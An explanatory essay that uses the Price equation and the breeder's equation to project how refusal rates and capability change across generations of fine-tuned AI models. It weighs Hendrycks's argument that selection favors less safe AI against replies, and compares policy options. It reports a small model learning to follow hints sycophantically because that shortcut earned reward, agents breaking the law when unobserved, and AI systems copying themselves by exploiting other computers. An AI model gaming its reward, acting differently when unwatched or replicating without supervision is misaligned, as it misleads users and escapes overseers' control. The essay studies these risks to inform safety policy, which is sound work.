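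Users may also object to how a model refuses more than to the refusal itself. In *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), users reacted most negatively to flat refusals and least negatively to partial answers. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) found that when refusals were infrequent, adding an explanation raised users' average satisfaction with them from 1.23 to 1.91. A developer could therefore reduce the pressure against safe models by improving how they refuse, without making them answer dangerous requests more often.

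## Projecting the safety of a population of models

In 1970, the geneticist George Price published an equation that combines selection with the changes between parents and children. It applies to AI models as well as to animals.

### The Price equation and the breeder's equation

Let zᵢ be the refusal rate of parent i, and let wᵢ be its number of children divided by the average number per parent, so that the w values average 1. The children of parent i refuse at an average rate of zᵢ + Δzᵢ. Parents with more children count for more in the next generation, so that generation's mean is

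next mean = E(wz) + E(wΔz),

where E is the average over all parents. Subtracting the parents' own mean, E(z), gives the change. Because E(w) = 1, the difference E(wz) − E(z) is the covariance of w and z, and

change in mean = Cov(w, z) + E(wΔz).

Cov(w, z) is the selection term and equals the selection differential S. E(wΔz) is the transmission term, the average difference between a child and its parent.

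Suppose three parent models refuse 90%, 80% and 70% of dangerous requests and have one, two and three children, respectively. The parents' mean refusal rate is 80%, but it is 76.7% when each parent is weighted by its number of children, so S is −3.3 points. If every child's refusal rate is 10 points lower than its parent's, the transmission term is −10 points, and the mean falls by 13.3 points, from 80% among the parents to 66.7% among the children.

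This is an accounting identity, so it holds for any population in which each child has one known parent, every model takes the same test and no models arrive from outside. But an analyst can't make forecasts with it alone, because they can calculate its terms only once the children exist.

A forecast needs an assumption about inheritance. The simplest is the straight line from earlier sections, child = a + b × parent + e, where e is the child's distance from the line. Putting this into the Price equation gives

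next mean = a + b × (mean + S) + Cov(w, e).

The last term is zero if the children of the most-copied parents are, on average, as safe as their parents' scores predict. If the mean would also stay the same without selection, then a = (1 − b) × mean, and the change reduces to bS. This is the breeder's equation, usually written R = h²S, where R is the response to selection and h² is the heritability. For a child with one parent, the slope b takes the place of h².

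The breeder's equation assumes that child traits depend linearly on parent traits, that traits don't shift systematically between parents and children, and that e is unrelated to the number of children. The second assumption is often wrong for refusals, since fine-tuning on harmless instructions can make nearly every child refuse less often than its parent.

### When heritable differences change nothing

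Richard Lewontin wrote the best-known conditions for evolution by natural selection. His 1980 version requires that the members of a population vary, that the variation is partly heritable, and that different variants leave different numbers of offspring. *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* (Godfrey-Smith, 2007) shows with several small examples that a population can meet all three conditions without changing.

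In an example from the philosopher Robert Brandon, richer people have more children and wealth is heritable, with a slope of 0.74, but many children end up poorer than their parents. The two effects cancel, so the next generation has the same distribution of wealth. Similarly, developers could favor safer parent models in every generation and see no improvement because fine-tuning removes the safety gained by this selection.

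In another example, three short and three tall individuals reproduce asexually. Tall parents generally have taller offspring, and the slope of average offspring height on parent height is 0.86 across the six parents. But one tall individual produces seven of the twelve offspring, and three of those seven are short. The average height stays the same because the individual with the most offspring passes on its height least reliably.

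This could easily happen with models. In Cao and colleagues' experiments, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B were equally safe, but their instruction-trained children complied with 44% and 18% of harmful requests. If both models had the same number of children, the children's average compliance rate would be 31%. If Llama had three times as many children as Qwen, it would be about 37%. The selection differential is zero in both cases because the parents have equal scores. The extra six points come from Cov(w, e), which the breeder's equation leaves out.

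The average can also stay the same when individuals in the middle reproduce most. Godfrey-Smith describes a population in which medium-sized individuals leave the most offspring, but some of those offspring are short or tall, which restores the original mix. Developers could produce the same pattern if they avoid building on both reckless models and models that refuse too much.

Godfrey-Smith proposes a stricter recipe for change. The trait must covary with the number of offspring, partly because it affects that number, and parents must pass it on without directional bias.

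### A projection for refusals and capability

Leaving out Cov(w, e) gives a simple projection:

next mean = a + b × (mean + S).

The values below are illustrative and don't come from any study. For refusals, a = 20, b = 0.5 and S = −5, so developers slightly prefer parents that refuse less. For capability, a = 2, b = 0.95 and S = +3.

| Generation | Refusal rate | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
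| Start | 90 | 70 |
| 1 | 62.5 | 71.4 |
| 2 | 48.8 | 72.6 |
| 3 | 41.9 | 73.9 |
| 10 | 35.1 | 80.8 |
| Resting level | 35 | 97 |

The resting level is the mean at which the population stops changing. Setting the next mean equal to the current one gives

resting level = a/(1 − b) + S × b/(1 − b).

The distance from this level shrinks by a factor of b each generation, so it halves every generation for refusals and about every 13 generations for capability.

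Transmission bias accounts for 50 points of the 55-point fall in refusals, and developers' selection of less cautious parents accounts for the other 5. Without selection, refusals would still fall from 90 to 40. Capability would also drift down without selection, from 70 to 40, so its climb toward 97 depends entirely on developers continuing to choose capable parents.

The difference comes from b/(1 − b), which is 1 when the slope is 0.5 and 19 when it is 0.95. A weakly heritable trait responds little to selection because each generation loses much of what selection achieved in the one before. This limits both the harm from developers who prefer unsafe parents and the benefit from developers who prefer safe ones. Suppose the slope is 0.5 and developers choose parents 10 points safer than they otherwise would, but only once. Refusals rise by 5 points in the next generation, but the gain falls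 to 2.5 points in the one after that and to below 1 point by the fourth. Developers would have to repeat the choice every generation to keep a 10-point gain.

### Why one generation of data isn't enough

Most fine-tuning experiments measure a single step, so they provide little evidence about the long run. In the next table, also illustrative, refusals fall from 90 to 62.5 in the first generation whatever the slope. S is −5 throughout, and the intercept a varies with the slope to keep this first drop the same.

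| Slope b | Intercept a | Generation 1 | Generation 2 | Generation 3 | Resting level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62.5 | 62.5 | 62.5 | 62.5 | 62.5 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 62.5 | 48.8 | 41.9 | 35 |
| 1 | −22.5 | 62.5 | 35 | 7.5 | 0, the floor |

If two traits lose the same amount in the first generation, the more heritable one ends up lower, because high heritability preserves the damage from earlier steps as well as the differences between parents. With a slope of 0, the child's refusal rate depends only on the fine-tuning data, so further fine-tuning of the same kind does no more damage. With a slope of 1, each generation loses another 27.5 points until the refusal rate reaches zero.

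Nobody has measured a and b for refusals over several generations of ordinary fine-tuning, so we don't know which row is most realistic. These values may also change from one generation to the next, since the owl preference in Vo and colleagues' experiment fell by almost half in the first step but by only about 10% in each later one.

The projection also measures time in generations rather than months. Godfrey-Smith compares two types of organism that each split into two, one after one day and the other after two. Both leave the same number of offspring, but the faster type doubles every day while the slower grows by a factor of 1.41 a day, so the faster type takes over. A hobbyist can fine-tune a model in an afternoon, while a new base model takes months, so lineages with short generations could make up a growing share of the population even if no one prefers them.

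### New models from developers

Real populations don't consist only of derivatives, because developers keep releasing new original models. Suppose that half of each generation comes fresh from developers with a refusal rate of 90%, and the other half descends from the existing population with the same illustrative values as before. Then

next mean = 0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × [20 + 0.5 × (mean − 5)].

The mean refusal rate falls from 90% to 76.3%, then to 72.8%, and settles at about 72%, twice the level it settles at without new models. If only a tenth of each generation is new, the rate settles at 45%, still higher than without new models.

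When the overall mean settles at 72%, however, the new models refuse 90% of dangerous requests and the derivatives only 53%. The average refusal rate that users encounter could be anywhere between 53% and 90%, depending on which models they choose.

An experiment with image generators suggests that adding real data can slow a decline in quality without stopping it. In *Model Collapse in the Self-Consuming Chain of Diffusion Finetuning*, Yoon, Hu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on a set of images, had it generate new ones, fine-tuned the original model on those, and repeated the process. Quality collapsed within a few rounds. When 90% of the training images in each round were real, quality declined much more slowly, but a standard measure of distance from the original images still about doubled in six rounds.

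Yoon and colleagues explain the collapse with quantitative genetics. They treat the generator's settings as selection that cuts off part of the range of images in each round, and prove that the average of a trait then drifts by a constant amount. This resembles the projection with a slope of 1, which has no resting level. The comparison with language models is loose, because the trait was image quality and real images are not the same as new models.

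### Safety as a side effect of selecting for capability

Developers don't have to care about refusals to change them. If they choose parents for capability, and capable parents tend to refuse less, refusals come under selection too. When only capability affects the choice and the two traits are related by a straight line,

S for refusals = β × S for capability,

where β is the difference in refusals that goes with a one-point difference in capability among parents. In the projection, S was +3 for capability and −5 for refusals. Developers could produce both by selecting only for capability if β were about −1.7.

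The sign of β matters more than its size, and it could well be positive. Nakao and Takemoto found that newer and larger open models violated medical ethics less often, so choosing capable parents might raise some safety traits. The sign could also differ between traits. For example, a developer who wants a model that follows instructions exactly may end up with one that refuses less but is no less honest.

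Training can produce the same side effect within one model. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, applied the Price equation to reinforcement learning. Their population is the set of prompts and answers that one model can produce, not a set of models. The "fitness" of an answer is how much more probable a training step makes it:

w = probability after the step / probability before it.

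If rewarded answers also tend to have some other trait, training makes that trait more common even though nobody rewards it. Soubki and colleagues call this hitchhiking and compare it to a Soviet breeding experiment in which foxes selected only for tameness also developed floppy ears and spotted coats.

They tested it by training Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a very small model, on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each question came with a hint about what another person had suggested, and the reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. They ran the training three times at each level of hint accuracy. When the hints were right 75% or 90% of the time, two of the three models followed almost every wrong hint in a later test. At 50%, one of the three did. Models trained with hints that were right 10% or 25% of the time, or with no hints, were hardly influenced. Following the hints was a shortcut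 that usually earned the reward, and the models that learned it became sycophantic.

Soubki and colleagues used the Price equation to calculate the change in sycophancy, and their calculation matched the measured change to within 0.016 on average. In a separate experiment, they tracked 15 internal features of a 2-billion-parameter model during training on school math. The calculated and measured changes in these features had a correlation of 0.98.

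These close matches are weaker evidence than they look. The Price equation is always true, so the experiments test only whether a sample of answers is large enough to estimate its terms. The calculation also uses the model's probabilities after each step, and Soubki and colleagues describe it as accounting rather than forecasting. The transmission term was zero by design in both experiments, because a sycophantic answer stays sycophantic whichever version of the model produces it, and because the researchers froze the layers where they measured the internal features. But in a population of models, the transmission term may be the largest source of change.

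### The argument that selection favors less safe AI

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that competition will spread AI systems with undesirable traits even if most people want safe ones. AI systems already meet Lewontin's conditions for natural selection because they vary, new versions resemble old ones, and companies copy the versions that succeed. Safety rules often reduce performance. An agent that is willing to break the law when it expects not to get caught has more options than one that never breaks it, so it will sometimes earn more for its owner. Companies that insist on the stricter agent will then fall behind those that don't.

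The argument is strongest as a claim about side effects. It needs only a persistent link between success and weak constraints (a negative β in the terms used above), not a person who wants a dangerous system or a system that wants to survive. One careful developer can't break that link, because less careful competitors will supply what the market rewards. Hendrycks adds that AI generations could eventually take minutes, which would leave little time to correct a bad trend.

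Hendrycks compares two chess programs as evidence that competition has already eroded safety. People could inspect the explicit rules of IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion in 1997. Two decades later, AlphaZero taught itself to play far better, but its workings are much harder to understand. Developers gave up transparency because the opaque systems performed better. Transparency is a safety property, but this one historical trade-off doesn't show that refusals or honesty will erode in the same way.

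The argument is weaker where it claims that any similarity between generations is enough. Any similarity may be enough for selection to have some effect, but in the projection the size of that effect depends heavily on the slope. A constant selection differential of −5 points eventually lowers the mean by 5 points if the slope is 0.5 and by 95 points if it is 0.95. The traits to worry about are therefore those that pass down faithfully. Willingness to accept harm might be one of them. Students of Tang and Yen's engineered Qwen3 teachers had slopes of 0.41 to 0.79. If those slopes held in every generation, a constant selection differential would eventually move the mean by 0.7 to 3.8 times its own size.

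In *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models*, Dalla Riva (2026) is more cautious than Hendrycks about applying evolutionary reasoning to lineages of models. The paper draws conclusions about competition between lineages only under explicit assumptions about heredity, variation and selection, and it tests its theory on tiny models.

### Replies to the argument

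The best-developed reply is that people breed AI systems much as they breed dogs. Boudry and Friederich's *The Selfish Machine?* accepts that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions but argues that those conditions don't determine which traits spread. Wild animals evolve to look after themselves because nobody chooses which of them reproduce. Breeders made many dogs gentle by refusing to breed from aggressive ones, and developers can likewise decide which models to release. Boudry and Friederich add that competition made aviation and nuclear power safer because customers and regulators demanded safety.

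Boudry and Friederich don't claim that bred systems are always safe. Some people breed fighting dogs, and armies may want lethal AI. Some developers already breed models for compliance by removing their refusals, and thousands of these models are public. Boudry and Friederich also concede that AI is harder to regulate than aircraft or reactors because it has far more uses and its workings are more opaque.

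Other replies concern the shape of the population. Safety keeps declining over the long run only if lineages are long, and most may be short, since adapters and quantized copies seldom have derivatives of their own. If every derivative came directly from an original model that refused 90% of dangerous requests, the illustrative values would keep derivatives at 62.5% rather than letting them fall to 35%. Developers also redesign models from scratch, which Boudry and Friederich count as another departure from ordinary evolution, and each redesign is a chance to restore safety.

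Most use is also concentrated in a few models. If 90% of conversations took place with original models that refused 90% of dangerous requests, and 10% with derivatives that refused 35%, the average refusal rate across conversations would be 84.5%, however many unsafe derivatives existed.

These replies are convincing for today's derivatives, but they depend heavily on a few large developers. In the projection where half of each generation is new, the refusal rate of new models has a two-thirds weight in the population's resting level. If competition lowered new models' refusal rate from 90% to 81%, the resting level would fall by 6 percentage points. Hendrycks's argument is therefore more worrying when applied to the companies that make original models than to the hobbyists who modify them.

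Human control may also work less well than the comparison with dogs suggests. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue that developers can test only the outward behavior of complex systems, so they may miss rare but catastrophic failures. They also argue that the most useful systems may be the hardest to control. A noisy test weakens selection. If its reliability is 0.5, parents that score 10 points above the mean are on average only 5 points safer than the mean. Selection doesn't act on failures too rare to appear in the test.

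Boudry responds in *What Does AI Want?* that breeders domesticated animals for thousands of years without understanding genetics. This is a fair point about ordinary traits, but it is less reassuring about rare AI disasters, which could do far more harm than a few dangerous dogs.

The two sides disagree less about AI systems that copy themselves. Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems replicated without explicit prompting and copied themselves by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. Boudry and Friederich accept that AI systems reproducing without human supervision would be a grave danger, and Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. Such agents would undermine most of the replies, because lineages could become long and no developer would choose which copies survived.

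### Comparing policies

Rana and Singh (2026) write in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* that regulators need a way to decide when to control replication, control heredity or reshape selection. In the projection, controlling heredity changes a and b, and controlling selection changes S. Controlling replication affects how many descendants each model has, and therefore the share of each generation that is new. The table compares modest changes to these values, all of which are illustrative, starting from the resting levels of 35% without new models and 71.7% when half of each generation is new.

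| Policy | Change in the projection | Without new models | With half new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make refusals survive fine-tuning better | a rises from 20 to 25 | 45% | 75.0% |
| Steer developers to safer parents in every generation | S rises from −5 to 0 | 40% | 73.3% |
| Steer developers to safer parents once | S rises for one generation only | 35% | 71.7% |
| Make new original models safer | Their refusal rate rises from 90 to 95% | Not applicable | 75.0% |
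| Increase the supply of new models | Their share rises from 50 to 60% | Not applicable | 76.3% |

A five-point improvement in transmission does twice as much as a five-point improvement in selection, because children inherit only half of any advantage their parents have. Durable safety training and automatic repair of uploaded models improve transmission, while safety labels and search rankings improve selection and must stay in place to have a lasting effect. For a trait with a slope of 0.95, selection would be almost as effective as transmission, so the best policy for refusals may not be best for other safety traits.

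The table does not show how hard each change would be to achieve, and a five-point change may be much easier in one row than in another. Increasing the supply of new models helps only if those models are safe and developers build on them instead of on older derivatives.

The strictest proposal is that the reproduction of AI systems remain under absolute, centralized human control. *Reply to Boudry* has an author at the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, and a press release from the centre reports this as the team's recommendation. Such control could work for agents that run on a company's own servers, but it is hard to see how it could cover open models, which anyone can copy and fine-tune at home.

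Rana and Singh propose more limited rules for powerful agent systems. These would bar agents from deploying themselves without supervision or acquiring cloud computing on their own, and would require developers to sign each variant so that they could later revoke it. Revoking a variant prevents future descendants, so it is a strong form of selection, but it does not affect copies outside the developer's control.

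They would also require developers to keep lineage records covering system prompts, memory, tools, adapters and merges. Researchers could use these records to match child models with the right parents and contexts, which they must do to replace the invented values of a, b and S with measured ones. The records would not make any model safer by themselves.
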